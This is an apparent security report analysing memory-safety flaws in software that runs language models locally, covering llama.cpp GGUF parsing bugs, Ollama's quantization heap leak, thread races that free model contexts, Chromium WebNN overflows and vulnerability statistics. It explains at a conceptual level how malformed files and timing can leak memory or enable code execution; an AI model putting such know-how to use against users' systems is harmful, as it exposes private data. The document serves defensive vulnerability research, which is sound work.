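The two teams had found seven flaws between them, but researchers later found more in the same parser. The formula fails here because the two searches were not really independent. Both teams concentrated on counts that the loader used to reserve memory, which are relatively easy to spot. Archibald also described only some of the flaws. Later changes to the code may have added others, since the developers had moved the parser to a new source file by 2025.

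As with the other engines, the number of reports depends partly on how hard people look, and Huntr's *GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* explains how such bugs work. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities from the August 2026 security conference, all found by the security firm Cyera. A new CVE may also concern old code. For example, the CVE that OSV lists for an assertion in the GGUF reader appeared in September 2026 but covers only builds up to b5693, from mid-2025.

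### Copies of llama.cpp in other products

llama.cpp is a library as well as a program, so its flaws can affect apps with other names. LM Studio and Jan, two desktop chat apps, use it to run GGUF models. Many phone chat apps compile it into the app, sometimes through a wrapper for the language in which the developers wrote the rest of the app. Archibald also mentions ctransformers and a Python package called llm as ways to reach the vulnerable loader.

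An app that uses llama.cpp may avoid some of the library's flaws, for example by mapping the weights instead of loading them into a reserved buffer, or by accepting only models that its developer has chosen. But if the app lets users open any GGUF file, an attacker can try to exploit it with a malicious file, just as with llama.cpp's own program.

Ollama uses llama.cpp and ggml but also has its own GGUF loader, written in Go. A flaw in llama.cpp's parser therefore may not affect every part of Ollama, and Ollama can have flaws that llama.cpp lacks. Vulners' *Ollama contains a heap out-of-bounds read vulnerability in the GGUF model loader* describes one such flaw in versions before 0.17.1. If a file declared a tensor offset and size that went past the end of the file, Ollama would read outside its buffer while compressing the model's weights.

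As with ExecuTorch, fixes reach users only when each product's developers adopt them. Keeping up takes work because llama.cpp changes quickly. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) shows that llama.cpp had reached build b12658 by late November 2026, more than 4,500 builds after the fix for CVE-2026-27940. Developers cannot test an app against every build, so they usually choose one and keep it for a while.

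llamafile shows how this works. It combines llama.cpp and, if the publisher wishes, a model in one executable file. Local Model Watch's *llamafile v0.10.7公開* (2026) reports that a release in early December updated the bundled copy of llama.cpp and fixed a heap buffer overflow in the handling of images. Executables that people downloaded earlier still contain the older engine until they replace them.

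Debian's public CVE record for the 2025 flaw lists a fixed ggml package based on source code from 11 July, one day after disclosure. Users may have received the package later, but the fix clearly reached Debian's packagers quickly.

The records for CVE-2026-27940 are less complete. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) lists llama.cpp as "needs evaluation" for two releases, and Debian's *CVE-2026-27940* contains only the note "check". Mind's *CVE-2026-27940* marks the llama.cpp package in Buildroot, a tool for building small Linux systems, as "exploitable". In such records, the term normally means that the flaw affects the package, even if nobody has written an exploit.

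A package may have the fix even if its record is unfinished. Debian has also packaged llama.cpp build 8941, which should include the fix because it is newer than b8146. These records cover the distributions' own packages, but an app such as LM Studio supplies its own copy of llama.cpp, and updating the system's package does not change that copy. The app's version number may not show which build it contains, so a user may need to look up the engine version in the app's settings or release notes to find out whether it has a particular fix.

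## Flaws that appear after the file has been parsed

Memory errors can occur long after a runtime's loader has finished with the model file. The runtime may convert the weights to another format, share the model between tasks, unload it to free memory or restore a saved conversation, and a mistake in any of these steps can cause an invalid memory access. The security company Cyera published flaws of this kind in Ollama in May 2026 and in llama.cpp in August.

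### Ollama's conversion step

CVE-2026-7482, which Cyera named Bleeding Llama, is an out-of-bounds read in Ollama versions before 0.17.1. It happens during quantization, which converts a model's weights to a less precise number format that takes less memory. For example, converting from F32 to F16 halves a model's size by storing each number in two bytes instead of four.

Ollama quantizes a model when a user creates a new model from an uploaded GGUF file and requests a different format. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), Ollama first parses the file and records each tensor's shape and type. It then converts each tensor to F32 and then to the requested format. It uses the tensor's shape to calculate how many numbers to convert, but before version 0.17.1 it never checked that the file contained that many.

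In Cyera's test, a tensor declared a million elements but came with far less data. Suppose the file held only 1,000 of them, at two bytes each:

bytes the conversion reads: 1,000,000 × 2 = 2,000,000  
bytes in the file: 1,000 × 2 = 2,000  
bytes from neighbouring memory: 1,998,000

A check for suspiciously large numbers would not have helped, because nothing overflows here and a million elements is an ordinary size for a tensor. The mistake is the same as in ExecuTorch's bundled programs, where the runtime used a tensor's shape without checking the length of its data.

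The difference is that Ollama wrote the extra bytes into the new model file as if they were weights. Ollama can also upload models to a registry, a server that stores them, and it did not require a password to create or upload a model. An attacker who could send requests to Ollama could therefore make it upload the file to their own server.

Cyera tested this on a server with three people using a language model. The uploaded file contained their prompts, the standing instructions given to other models, and environment variables, which are settings a program receives at startup and often include keys for other services. Cyera describes the result as a leak of the entire heap, but a single read covers only the memory after the buffer, so the amount of private data would vary between attempts.

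The entry in Go's vulnerability database, OSV's *GO-2026-5748* (2026), mentions only a possible crash. Anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the flaw, because Cyera had already demonstrated a leak, which is much more harmful.

### Why Go did not prevent it

Ollama's loader is written in Go, a memory-safe language. Go stores a length with every slice, which is a view of a buffer, and stops the program if an access falls outside that length. But Go's "unsafe" package lets programmers work with raw addresses, and Ollama used it in the conversion step.

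CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) traces the out-of-bounds read to `unsafe.Slice`, a function that builds a slice from an address and a length. Go cannot verify that the length is correct. Ollama passed the element count from the file as the length, so Go's later bounds checks used a limit set by the attacker.

Cyera describes another way the same fault could occur. For formats such as F16, Ollama passed an address and the element count to a conversion function from ggml. That library is written in C and C++, so Go does not check its memory accesses. According to Cyera, Ollama used "unsafe" nowhere else, so a single exception to Go's rules was enough to expose the process's memory.

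The developers added two checks, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes. Before reading a tensor, Ollama now confirms that its offset and size stay within the file. It also checks the length of the data immediately before the conversion:

elements × bytes per element ≤ bytes of data

The first check alone would have rejected the file in Cyera's test. The second still helps if a later code change lets a tensor reach the conversion step by another path.

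### The date of the fix

Ollama most likely released version 0.17.1 in late February 2026, or in early March at the latest. GCVE gives 25 February as the date the flaw became public, and according to Cyera's timeline, Ollama's developers shared their proposed fix the same day. The release date of 1 May in trackr.live's *Bleeding Llama* cannot be right, because the FreeBSD operating system's package collection had moved to the later version 0.17.7 on 11 March (yuri, 2026, *misc/ollama*).

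The May date may come from a mix-up with the CVE, which Cyera says appeared on 1 May. (The record itself is dated 4 May. Cyera's timeline is not reliable to the day, and even has an entry for 29 February 2026, a date that did not exist.)

For about two months, a fix was available without a public warning. GitHub (2026) reproduces the release notes for 0.17.1, which list six changes but no security fix. Cyera had warned the developers on 26 February that users would not realise the update was urgent. Users who waited for a security notice before updating remained exposed until May.

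Another researcher, Jeremy Brown, appears to have found the same flaw with the help of AI. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates disclosures between researchers and vendors, notified Ollama on 9 February, a week after Cyera's report. It got no reply, and on 22 April it announced that no patch was available, although version 0.17.1 had been out for weeks.

Brown's finding has a separate number, CVE-2026-5757, and CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026) lists only version 0.13.5 as affected. Version 0.17.1 very probably fixes it too, because its new checks are the ones the CERT Coordination Center had called for. The CVE record also mentions a use-after-free without giving its location, which leaves a small doubt. A security scanner may report the one flaw as two and show one of them as having no fix.

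### Desktop computers and exposed servers

Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet, but does not explain how it counted them. The figure covers all exposed servers, vulnerable or not, and some must already have been running a fixed version by May.

According to Ollama's documentation, the program listens by default only on 127.0.0.1, an address that other computers cannot reach. Cyera states instead that Ollama accepts connections from the network by default. GCVE agrees with the documentation but adds that many people change the setting. The Windows desktop client listens on the same local address, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026).

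An ordinary desktop installation is therefore one of the 300,000 only if its owner has opened it to the network. The flaw's severity score of 9.1 is based on a network attack that requires no login, which fits an exposed server much better than a laptop with default settings.

A desktop user could still have triggered the flaw by downloading a malformed model and quantizing it. Ollama would have copied some of its own memory into the quantized file on the user's disk. The person who made the malformed model could have read that memory only if the user shared the file.

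### One thread frees what another is using

In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) examined three parts of llama.cpp for Cyera: the code that connects Android apps to the native library, the server's loading and unloading of models, and the handling of GGUF metadata. Some of their ten findings are familiar integer overflows and out-of-bounds reads. The use-after-free flaws in the Android code and the server have a different cause and can occur even with a valid model.

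Both flaws involve threads, which are sequences of instructions that run alongside each other in the same program and share memory. An Android app normally uses one thread for its screen and buttons and another for the model, so that the app doesn't freeze while the model runs.

llama.cpp's sample code for Android stored the address of the model's context in one place that every thread used. The context holds the working data for a session, including what the model has computed about the text so far. Things could go wrong in this order:

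1. The background thread starts a benchmark that uses the context.
2. The user leaves the chat, and the interface thread frees the context.
3. The background thread continues the benchmark at the old address.

By then, the memory at that address may hold something else. If the user leaves after the benchmark finishes, the same code works correctly. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which thread finishes first.

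The sample had a lock, which makes one thread wait while another uses shared data, but the lock did not prevent this sequence. One fix is for the benchmark to hold the lock until it has finished with the context, and for the code that frees the context to wait for the same lock. Another is to count how many threads are using the context and free it only when the count reaches zero.

The faulty sample code was in builds b1886 to b7445. Tokarev and Itach report that developers copied it into dozens of projects. They name five Android apps that run models through llama.cpp, but do not show that any of them contained the faulty version.

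llama.cpp's developers replaced the sample in build b7446, in December 2025. The new version passes calls from the app's Kotlin code to the model one at a time, which prevents the race in an app that uses no other route. Its native part still has no lock, so other native code in the same app could cause the problem again. Tokarev and Itach therefore count the flaw as partly patched. Apps that copied the old sample do not get even the partial fix until their developers replace it.

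The Android flaw's CVE number is uncertain. Tokarev and Itach call it CVE-2026-70640, but they also state that their ten findings are numbered CVE-2026-43622 to CVE-2026-43632, except CVE-2026-43625. (Underhill says the skipped number belongs to another product, CodexBar.) The range without that number already has ten numbers, so CVE-2026-70640 would be an eleventh. It may be a typing error or a later replacement. Developers can identify the flaw more reliably from the affected builds.

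### A demonstration of code execution

Tokarev and Itach used the Android flaw to execute code in a demonstration app on a 64-bit Arm system. The earlier reports on llama.cpp's GGUF loader provide weaker evidence because their published tests ended in crashes or AddressSanitizer traces.

For the attack to work, the attacker must influence the input that the app passes to the model, and something must make the app free the context while another thread is using it. The attacker also needs to know where the app's code is in memory. Tokarev and Itach suggest two ways to get this information but do not make clear which one the demonstration used. One way requires the attacker to have code running inside the app already, and an attacker in that position would gain little from the flaw.

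The demonstration also relied on the benchmark function, because it keeps the context in use for a long time. Many chat apps have no reason to offer a benchmark. Tokarev and Itach consider an attack during ordinary text generation plausible, but do not report carrying one out.

A successful attacker would get only the app's permissions, not control of the whole phone, but those permissions could still give access to private conversations and saved login details. The demonstration showed that an attacker can use this flaw to execute code under favourable conditions. It is still unknown whether a stranger could do so in a finished app, for example by sending it a document.

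### A server that unloads its model

llama.cpp includes a server program, llama-server, that answers requests from other software. It has an optional setting that unloads the model after a period without requests, which frees memory for other work. With this setting on, the server's main thread can free the model while another thread is still handling a request, and that thread may then use the freed vocabulary, the table that turns text into numbers for the model.

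Before handling a request, the server checks that the model is loaded, but this only shows that the model was there at that moment, as NVD's *CVE-2026-43632* explains. ExecuTorch had a similar weakness, in which a later instruction replaced a value that had been checked at load time. In the server, the change comes from another thread, so it can happen between almost any two steps.

The flaw has two CVE numbers, CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632, because different kinds of request reach the freed vocabulary by different routes. Tokarev and Itach say one repair would fix both.

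AddressSanitizer confirmed that one thread freed the memory and another used it. In further tests, Tokarev and Itach got the server to use their data as a memory address about once per 100 attempts. They did not take the attack further, and they state that code execution would need more work, including a way around address randomization.

This evidence does not fully support the public record. CVE Program's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026) describes the flaw as allowing code execution, and the "RCE" in its title stands for remote code execution. NVD's wording for the second number, "potential code execution", fits the tests better. The attack also works only if the idle setting is on, the attacker can reach the server, and, as Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* notes, requests arrive in a narrow window while the server is going idle.

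The developers introduced this flaw on 21 December 2025 along with the idle setting, four days after they had replaced the Android sample, which had a similar fault. Because the flaw was new, repairing old code would not have prevented it. For most reported flaws in llama.cpp, it is hard to tell whether the mistake is new or years old.

Another use-after-free, CVE-2026-39909, followed in August 2026 in the llama.cpp program that spreads a model's work across several computers. It is not one of Cyera's ten. CraftedSignal's *Use-After-Free Vulnerability in llama.cpp RPC Server* (2026) says that the flaw permits remote code execution but lists the state of the evidence as "Unknown". People who run a chat app on one computer do not need the affected program.

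### Patches and a disputed disclosure

When Tokarev and Itach checked build b9445 on 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched. They included both server flaws, the flaw in restoring saved conversations (CVE-2026-43629), and an unchecked multiplication in a function that reserves memory for input. Cyera has published its own patches for all five, which developers can apply if they compile llama.cpp themselves.

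Records from August list no fixed build for the first server flaw. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026) listed its package as "needs evaluation" on 7 August, and Red Hat's bug report (2026) was still marked "NEW" on 12 August.

The CVE Program's record, updated on 14 August, lists the affected builds as b7492 to b9060. This could wrongly suggest that newer builds are safe, as Tokarev and Itach had found the flaw in b9445. By late November llama.cpp was more than 3,000 builds further on. The developers may well have fixed the flaw by then, but a high build number does not prove it. Operators who have not confirmed the fix can avoid both server flaws by leaving the idle setting off.

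The published timeline of the disclosure comes from Cyera, whose researchers reported the first flaw to llama.cpp in July 2025. The maintainers closed that report in January 2026 without a fix. They closed the Android reports on the day they received them, and closed the server report around May, also without a fix. MITRE, which runs the CVE system, did not assign CVE numbers despite months of requests, so Cyera turned to VulnCheck, a company that can also assign them.

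Cyera's account does not include the maintainers' reasons for closing the reports. Closing the Android reports makes sense because the developers had already removed the code three weeks earlier. It is less clear why they closed the server report while the flaw remained, but they may have disagreed about its severity or planned to deal with it separately. The closures therefore do not establish that the maintainers ignored the reports.

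### What checking the file cannot prevent

Bleeding Llama is the only flaw in this section that depends on a malformed model file, and a better check at load time would have stopped it. Preventing the others requires checks at different times.

| Step after loading | What can go wrong | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Converting weights | the shape promises more data than the file contains | comparing the two before each conversion |
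| Closing a chat | one thread frees a context that another is using | a lock that covers the whole use, or a count of users |
| Unloading an idle model | a request continues with a freed vocabulary | keeping the model until every request has finished |
| Restoring a conversation | sizes in the saved state do not fit the memory reserved | checking the saved state as strictly as a model file |

Bundling a trusted model in a signed app does not protect against the Android flaw, because the race condition can occur with any model. The attacker exploits it through the text the app receives and the timing of events, which the signature does not cover.

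When llama.cpp loads a saved state file, it has to treat the sizes in it as untrusted, even if it checked the original model thoroughly. These files are easy to overlook because the program normally writes them itself, but another program may be able to change them, or a user may copy them from someone else's computer.

Ordinary fuzzing is also poorly suited to finding races, because a fuzzer that loads one file, runs the model and exits never frees a context during a computation. Tokarev and Itach found their two cases by reading the code. They wrote out the steps of normal operation, split them between two threads and looked for a point where one thread could free something the other still needed. They then built tests to see whether that order of events could occur, and found that some of the suspicious cases could not be triggered.

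## Browser flaws reachable from a web page

Most of the flaws described so far require somebody to open a malformed file. WebNN, a browser interface for neural networks, removes that step. A page's script describes a network, and the browser runs it with the libraries and chips on the visitor's device. A video-call site could use it to blur a speaker's background without sending the picture to a server. The World Wide Web Consortium's draft *Web Neural Network API* (2024) defines the interface as a hardware-independent abstraction layer.

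Google, Intel and Microsoft develop WebNN together in Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome and Microsoft Edge. In 2026 Google fixed a series of memory flaws in WebNN and rated three of them critical.

### From page script to native code

A script first asks the browser for a context, which represents the hardware that will do the work. It then declares the network's inputs, supplies the weights and adds operators one at a time. For part of a small language model, it might ask for a matrix multiplication:

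input: 1 × 128 × 768  
weights: 768 × 3,072  
output: 1 × 128 × 3,072

The browser checks that the two inner dimensions, both 768, match, and then works out the output's shape itself instead of taking it from the script. With four-byte numbers, the output needs 1,572,864 bytes. If the whole graph passes such checks, the browser converts it into a form that a native library accepts. The script can then send in data, run the graph and read the result.

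The script runs in the page's own process, but Chromium hands the native work to its GPU process, which also draws pages on the screen. *WebNN Overview and Status Update* (Hu and Zhang, 2024) describes WebNN as reaching the hardware through the operating system's own machine-learning interfaces. Chromium uses Core ML on macOS and LiteRT on Android, and it can use either ONNX Runtime or LiteRT on Windows. *Intent to Experiment* (Chromestatus, 2025), Chromium's notice of a public trial, mentions browser options that save a page's graph in the format of each of these three libraries. The choice of library changes quickly. In June 2024, Chrome engineer Reilly Grant wrote that the team had the most experience with Microsoft's DirectML on Windows and was still prototyping with Core ML.

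The browser writes the model file, so a page cannot put a false offset in a FlatBuffer or a false string length in a header. This rules out many of the loader flaws found in ExecuTorch and llama.cpp. But the page still chooses the operators, their settings, the tensor shapes and the data, which is enough to cause the kind of size errors that fuzzers found in individual kernels.

Conversion also creates an opportunity for disagreement, because the browser and the library may each calculate an output's size. According to W3C's *WebML WG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting of WebNN's designers, libraries gave inconsistent results for one case of max pooling, an operator that keeps the largest value in each window of neighbouring values. The problem arose when a window covered only padding, the filler added around the edges. Take a row of four values with one padding value at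 the end, a window two values wide and a step of two:

(4 + 1 − 2) ÷ 2 + 1 = 2.5, which rounds up to 3 outputs

The last of the three windows starts on the padding value and contains no real data. The group decided to ignore such windows and adjust the output size, which leaves two outputs here. If a browser reserved room for two numbers and the library wrote three, the third would cause a heap buffer overflow. The minutes record this as a correctness issue and report no memory error, but a vague size rule is a security risk when two programs must apply it the same way.

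### What a hostile page gains

The victim only has to visit a web page. They don't have to download a model file or import it into a chat app, and the file doesn't pass through a model hub that could scan it.

The attacker also has a program, the page's script, running on the victim's device throughout the attack, unlike somebody who uploads a malformed model to a hub. The script can run a graph, read the output and build another graph in response. If a flaw makes the browser read past a buffer and put the extra bytes in an output tensor, the script can immediately read them and send them to the attacker's server. It could also search them for an address that defeats address randomization. In Ollama, by contrast, an attacker had to upload a whole model to get the leaked memory out.

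A WebNN flaw that leaks data from the GPU process could expose other sites' data, because one GPU process normally serves every open tab. WebNN flaws could defeat either of the two main goals that Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* give for features that use models: preventing arbitrary code execution and preventing one site's user information from being disclosed to another.

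During a review of the draft WebNN specification, a critic argued that the operators were complex enough to make out-of-bounds accesses likely, and that WebNN amounted to a new scripting language for hostile sites. The working group rejected the comparison to a scripting language but accepted the concern about memory, and agreed to cover it in the test suite and the specification's security advice. Operators that change a tensor's shape partway through a calculation, such as splitting and slicing, were a particular concern.

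Chromestatus similarly compares WebNN with WebGPU, the browser interface for graphics chips. It describes the risks as similar but WebNN as less expressive, since a WebGPU page can write its own small programs while a WebNN page picks from a fixed set of operators. WebNN does give a page less freedom, but that is less reassuring about the underlying code, because each operator may lead to a different native kernel in each library.

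WebNN is off by default in frames from other sites, so an advertisement embedded in a news page cannot use it unless the news site allows it.

### The 2026 bulletins

Google's bulletins label most of these flaws "WebML", the name of the Chromium component that contains WebNN. The table combines FreeBSD's copies of the March and April bulletins with Google's post for Chrome 151.

| CVE | Fixed in Chrome | Type of flaw | Chromium's rating |
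|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-3913 | 146 (March) | heap buffer overflow | critical |
| CVE-2026-3914 | 146 | integer overflow | high |
| CVE-2026-3915 | 146 | heap buffer overflow | high |
| CVE-2026-3920 | 146 | out-of-bounds access | high |
| CVE-2026-5858 | 147 (April) | heap buffer overflow | critical |
| CVE-2026-5859 | 147 | integer overflow | critical |
| CVE-2026-5867 | 147 | heap buffer overflow | high |
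| CVE-2026-5869 | 147 | heap buffer overflow | high |
| CVE-2026-5885 | 147 | input not properly validated | medium |
| CVE-2026-5915 | 147 | input not properly validated | low |
| CVE-2026-17858 | 151 | use of uninitialised memory | medium |

Google fixed two more in Chrome 148 in May, CVE-2026-8509 and CVE-2026-8531, and another in Chrome 150 in June, CVE-2026-14087.

WebML accounted for only four of the 29 fixes in March and six of the 60 in April, but these included every flaw rated critical in either month. In Chrome 151, it accounted for one of the 370 fixes and none of the seven critical flaws. Google itself reported the great majority of the 370, so its staff and tools had evidently searched the browser widely and found one WebNN flaw worth listing. This is some evidence that the spring's fixes had removed the easier bugs, though Google may not have examined WebML closely in such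 a broad search.

Researchers reported the four March flaws between 4 and 12 February, when Google was about to open WebNN to public trial. Tobias Wienand reported both heap buffer overflows, a researcher called cinzinga reported the integer overflow, and Google found the out-of-bounds access. Although Google had been fuzzing WebNN, outside researchers found at least three flaws that its testing had missed or not yet reached.

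According to Heise's *Chrome update patches a critical vulnerability*, Google paid Wienand $33,000 for CVE-2026-3913 and cinzinga $43,000 for CVE-2026-3914. Google paid more for the flaw with the lower severity rating, so a larger bounty does not always mean a more severe flaw.

Heise also says CVE-2026-3913 lets attackers execute their own code. The official description, reproduced in Mondoo's *Heap buffer overflow in WebML in Google Chrome prior to 146* (2026), is less definite: an attacker could "potentially exploit heap corruption via a crafted HTML page". Neither description includes a public demonstration of code execution, and the same is true of many of the llama.cpp advisories.

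### What "critical" means

Chromium rates a flaw critical only if it could let an attacker run code with the user's privileges during ordinary browsing. It usually rates a flaw high if the attacker's code would stay inside the page's sandbox, which limits what a compromised process can reach.

WebNN can meet the higher standard because its native code runs in the GPU process, which has a looser sandbox than the page's process because it has to talk to graphics drivers. A typical attack on a browser needs one flaw to take over the page's process and another to escape its strict sandbox. If an ordinary script can corrupt memory in the GPU process directly, the attacker may not need the first flaw. An early design ran WebNN's CPU graphs inside the page's process, where the same kind of error would have given an attacker less access.

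An ordinary script cannot trigger some errors in the GPU process because the browser's checks stop the bad values first. An attacker who has taken over the page's process can bypass any checks that run there and send the values directly. Chromium rates such flaws lower because the attacker first needs a separate flaw to take over that process. It would still normally rate a complete sandbox escape high, so a low rating implies that the memory error is also of limited use to the attacker.

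That reasoning does not obviously explain CVE-2026-5915. Wiz, a security company, describes it as an out-of-bounds write that a malicious page can trigger without special privileges. Chromium rated it low, but its CVSS score is 8.1, which is high. Wienand reported CVE-2026-3913 and CVE-2026-3915 two days apart. Both are heap buffer overflows in the same component, but only one is rated critical, and the public descriptions don't explain the difference.

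### Who could have been attacked

WebNN was off by default in the versions of Chrome that contained the March and April flaws. People could turn it on through Chrome's experimental settings page, but few apart from developers would have had a reason to.

Google planned to widen access through an origin trial, in which a site's owner signs up for a key that switches on an unfinished feature for the site's visitors, who don't have to change any settings. The trial was due to begin in Chrome 145, but in January Grant postponed it because of "release-blocking issues". Google's *Chrome 146 beta* (2026) announced the trial again on 11 February, but Grant postponed it a second time after people reported more such issues in the beta version.

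Grant did not say what the issues were. Wienand reported CVE-2026-3915 on 12 February, the day after the beta announcement, so it may well have been one of them, though ordinary bugs can also delay a release.

The trial finally appears in Google's *Chrome 147* (2026), the release notes for the 7 April version. By then Google had fixed all ten flaws that the table lists for March and April, so an attacker could not have used them against people running the stable version of Chrome with its default settings. Three of the flaws were rated critical, but the ratings measure what a successful attack could do, regardless of how many people had the feature switched on.

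The flaws that Google fixed from May onwards deserve more concern, because the trial was running before those fixes arrived. A malicious site could have signed up for a key like any other site, although it would have had to give Google its web address and could have lost the key. Google's *Chrome 149* (2026), the release notes for the 2 June version, does not list WebNN among the features newly available to everyone. Edge also ran a trial, and Microsoft's *WebNN [Closed]* gives its expiry date as 11 August 2026.

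Phones were less exposed than desktop computers. In February Grant excluded Android from the planned trial because WebNN was still immature there. WebNN on Android could use only the phone's main processor, so Grant expected the exclusion to make little difference to the trial. Chrome on iPhones generally uses Apple's browser engine, WebKit, and at the time of the trial notice Apple had said nothing publicly about adding WebNN to it.

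### Where the faults lay

A bulletin entry such as "Integer overflow in WebML" does not identify the faulty code. The mistake could be in Chromium's own graph code, a library included in Chrome, or an operating system library.

Which component contains the bug matters even to people who never use WebNN. A bug in Chromium's graph code affects only browsers built on Chromium, but one in LiteRT or ONNX Runtime could affect any app that includes the same version, and a model file might trigger it there. Apple has to fix a bug in Core ML through a system update, and Chrome can only refuse graphs that would trigger it.

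Google may keep a bug's details private until most users have the fix. It also keeps them private if the bug is in a third-party library that other projects use and have not yet fixed. Long secrecy could therefore mean that the fault is in a shared runtime, but does not prove it. According to Wiz's entry on CVE-2026-5915, that bug's details were still restricted.

Dates also do not show whether a flaw was in a runtime or in Chromium's own code. ONNX Runtime's developers fixed many size calculations in the same months, but Chromium's graph code does similar arithmetic, so matching one of those fixes to an integer overflow in Chrome by date and type would be little better than a guess. Without the bug reports or the corrected code, these flaws are evidence about WebNN as a whole and not about any particular runtime.

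### Shapes that arrive late

A planned change to WebNN will let dimensions vary after a graph is built, which will make the browser's checks harder. At present a page must fix every dimension when it builds a graph, so the browser can check all the shapes once, before any data arrives. Fixed dimensions suit photographs of a standard size, but a language model's input grows with every word. Web frameworks work around the limit, but this slows them considerably.

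W3C's *WebML WG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of a meeting on 13 August, describes a proposal to let a page leave some dimensions open. The matrix multiplication above could then have an input of 1 × n × 768, with n supplied on each run:

n = 128: output of 1,572,864 bytes  
n = 4,096: output of 50,331,648 bytes

When the page builds the graph, the browser could check only basic things, such as whether the data types match. On each run, it would have to work out every shape in the graph from the actual inputs and check them all again. A buffer reserved for 128 words would be too small for 4,096, so relying on a check from an earlier run would be unsafe.

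One proposed operator takes a tensor's new shape from another tensor. Grant pointed out that the browser cannot check such a shape in advance, because the graph computes it partway through execution. Ningxin Hu, who presented the proposal, replied that WebNN would compute the shapes itself before passing the work to the native library. This is safer, provided that the library computes the same shapes.

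The developers had tested a prototype with the ONNX Runtime backend on 56 real models, and wanted to know whether LiteRT and Core ML could support the same design. Testing on real models shows whether a feature works, but these models seldom contain the extreme dimensions an attacker would choose. Grant agreed that the team could start adding the code to Chromium in small pieces once the group had approved the design, and asked the team to consider all possible security issues.

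## Counts, severity scores and signs of real attacks

Sen and colleagues provide the most direct count of flaws in software that runs language models locally. They searched the US National Vulnerability Database for llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI by name, checked every result by hand and kept 60 flaws. An attacker can trigger 25 of them (42%) through a model file or the material distributed with it.

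### From 60 flaws to 11

Only 18 of the 25 are faults in parsing a model file. The other seven don't require a memory error. Four of them concern how Ollama fetches and stores models, such as file paths that lead outside the intended folder, and three involve running code that somebody deliberately put in a model, for example in a pickle file.

| Product | All flaws | Triggered by a model artifact | Parsing faults |
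|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| vLLM | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| Ollama | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| LocalAI | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 25 | 18 |

The parsing faults in llama.cpp are five heap buffer overflows, three integer overflows, an out-of-bounds array access, a use of uninitialised memory and a null pointer error. Those in Ollama are two divisions by zero, two unlimited memory requests and three crashes on incomplete or malformed data. Go's checks stopped Ollama before it could access the wrong memory, so at most 11 of the 60 flaws (18%) are memory-safety flaws that a model file can trigger.

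The 42% figure also depends on the choice of products. vLLM, a server engine, accounts for 25 of the 60 flaws, but only two of its flaws involve model artifacts. Without vLLM, the share rises to 23 out of 35, or 66%.

The individual entries are well supported. Public test cases existed for 36 of the 60 flaws, and Sen and colleagues wrote their own for the other 24. They reproduced all but two of the flaws, both in vLLM.

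### What LIMAScan found and missed

Sen and colleagues then used the patterns in their dataset to build a testing tool, LIMAScan. It sends malformed model files and unusual requests to a running program and checks whether the program crashes, runs out of memory, logs a serious error or reveals private data. It ran 33 tests in about four minutes and found seven new flaws.

Four of the seven involve model artifacts, two in Ollama and two in LocalAI. Both Ollama flaws come from converting a number in the file to an unsuitable integer type, and one LocalAI flaw is an unlimited memory request. These three only crash the program. The other LocalAI flaw concerns a model's configuration, not its tensors. LIMAScan also found two new ways to crash llama.cpp, both through requests that exhausted the stack, not through model files. It therefore found no new memory corruption in any of the four products.

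LIMAScan's results are weak evidence that llama.cpp's loader was sound, because it ran only five tests on llama.cpp. It tested build b8149, which came three builds after the fix for CVE-2026-27940 and contained the server's use-after-free flaws that Cyera disclosed later.

LIMAScan missed the Bleeding Llama leak in Ollama 0.17.0, the release just before the fix. Its three tests found two ways to crash Ollama, but the leak occurs only when Ollama converts a model's weights, and it can happen without a crash.

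Sen and colleagues also report that LIMAScan triggered 13 known flaws that were still unpatched. That figure is less reliable because it includes three model-artifact flaws in LocalAI, while their dataset lists no flaws of that type for LocalAI.

### Earlier counts from deep-learning frameworks

Missing tensor checks were already common in the frameworks that developers use to build models. For *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (2024), Lai, Chen and colleagues searched code changes in TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, Caffe and the image-processing library OpenCV for words such as "overflow" and "crash". They reviewed the matches by hand and classed 3,049 problems as vulnerabilities.

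Some of the problems were specific to deep learning, and 68.95% of those came from failing to check a tensor's size, dimensions, rank, shape, value or type. Another 28.03% came from failing to check an operator's settings. The percentages do not apply to all 3,049 problems. Unchecked settings made up 9.65% of the full set, which allows a rough estimate:

9.65 ÷ 28.03 = 34% of all the problems were specific to deep learning  
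34% × 68.95% = about 24% of all the problems involved unchecked tensors

Most of these omissions probably did not lead to memory corruption. Lai and colleagues labelled 6.25% of the problems specific to deep learning as out-of-bounds writes and 4.96% as out-of-bounds reads, compared with 19.30% as divisions by zero. The share of memory errors may be higher, because nearly half of the problems have only a general label for poor input checking.

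The study also compared its results with the number of entries in NVD on 10 January 2023:

| Project | Entries in NVD | Vulnerabilities that Lai and colleagues identified |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 407 | 2,154 |
| OpenCV | 35 | 563 |
| PyTorch | 1 | 217 |
| Caffe | 0 | 70 |
| Keras | 0 | 45 |

NVD alone listed 407 times as many vulnerabilities for TensorFlow as for PyTorch. In the projects' own records, the ratio was about 10 to 1. Even that ratio may exaggerate the difference, because Lai and colleagues tuned their search terms on TensorFlow's security advisories. Their definition of a vulnerability is also broad enough to include some ordinary bugs that an attacker might be unable to exploit.

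TensorFlow's NVD total was 34 in 2020. According to Christou and colleagues, TensorFlow received more than 280 CVE numbers for memory-safety problems in 2021 and 2022.

### Why the counts follow attention

Many of TensorFlow's CVEs came from fuzzing research, including 84 from ConFL, so the rise in CVEs does not mean that its developers became more careless.

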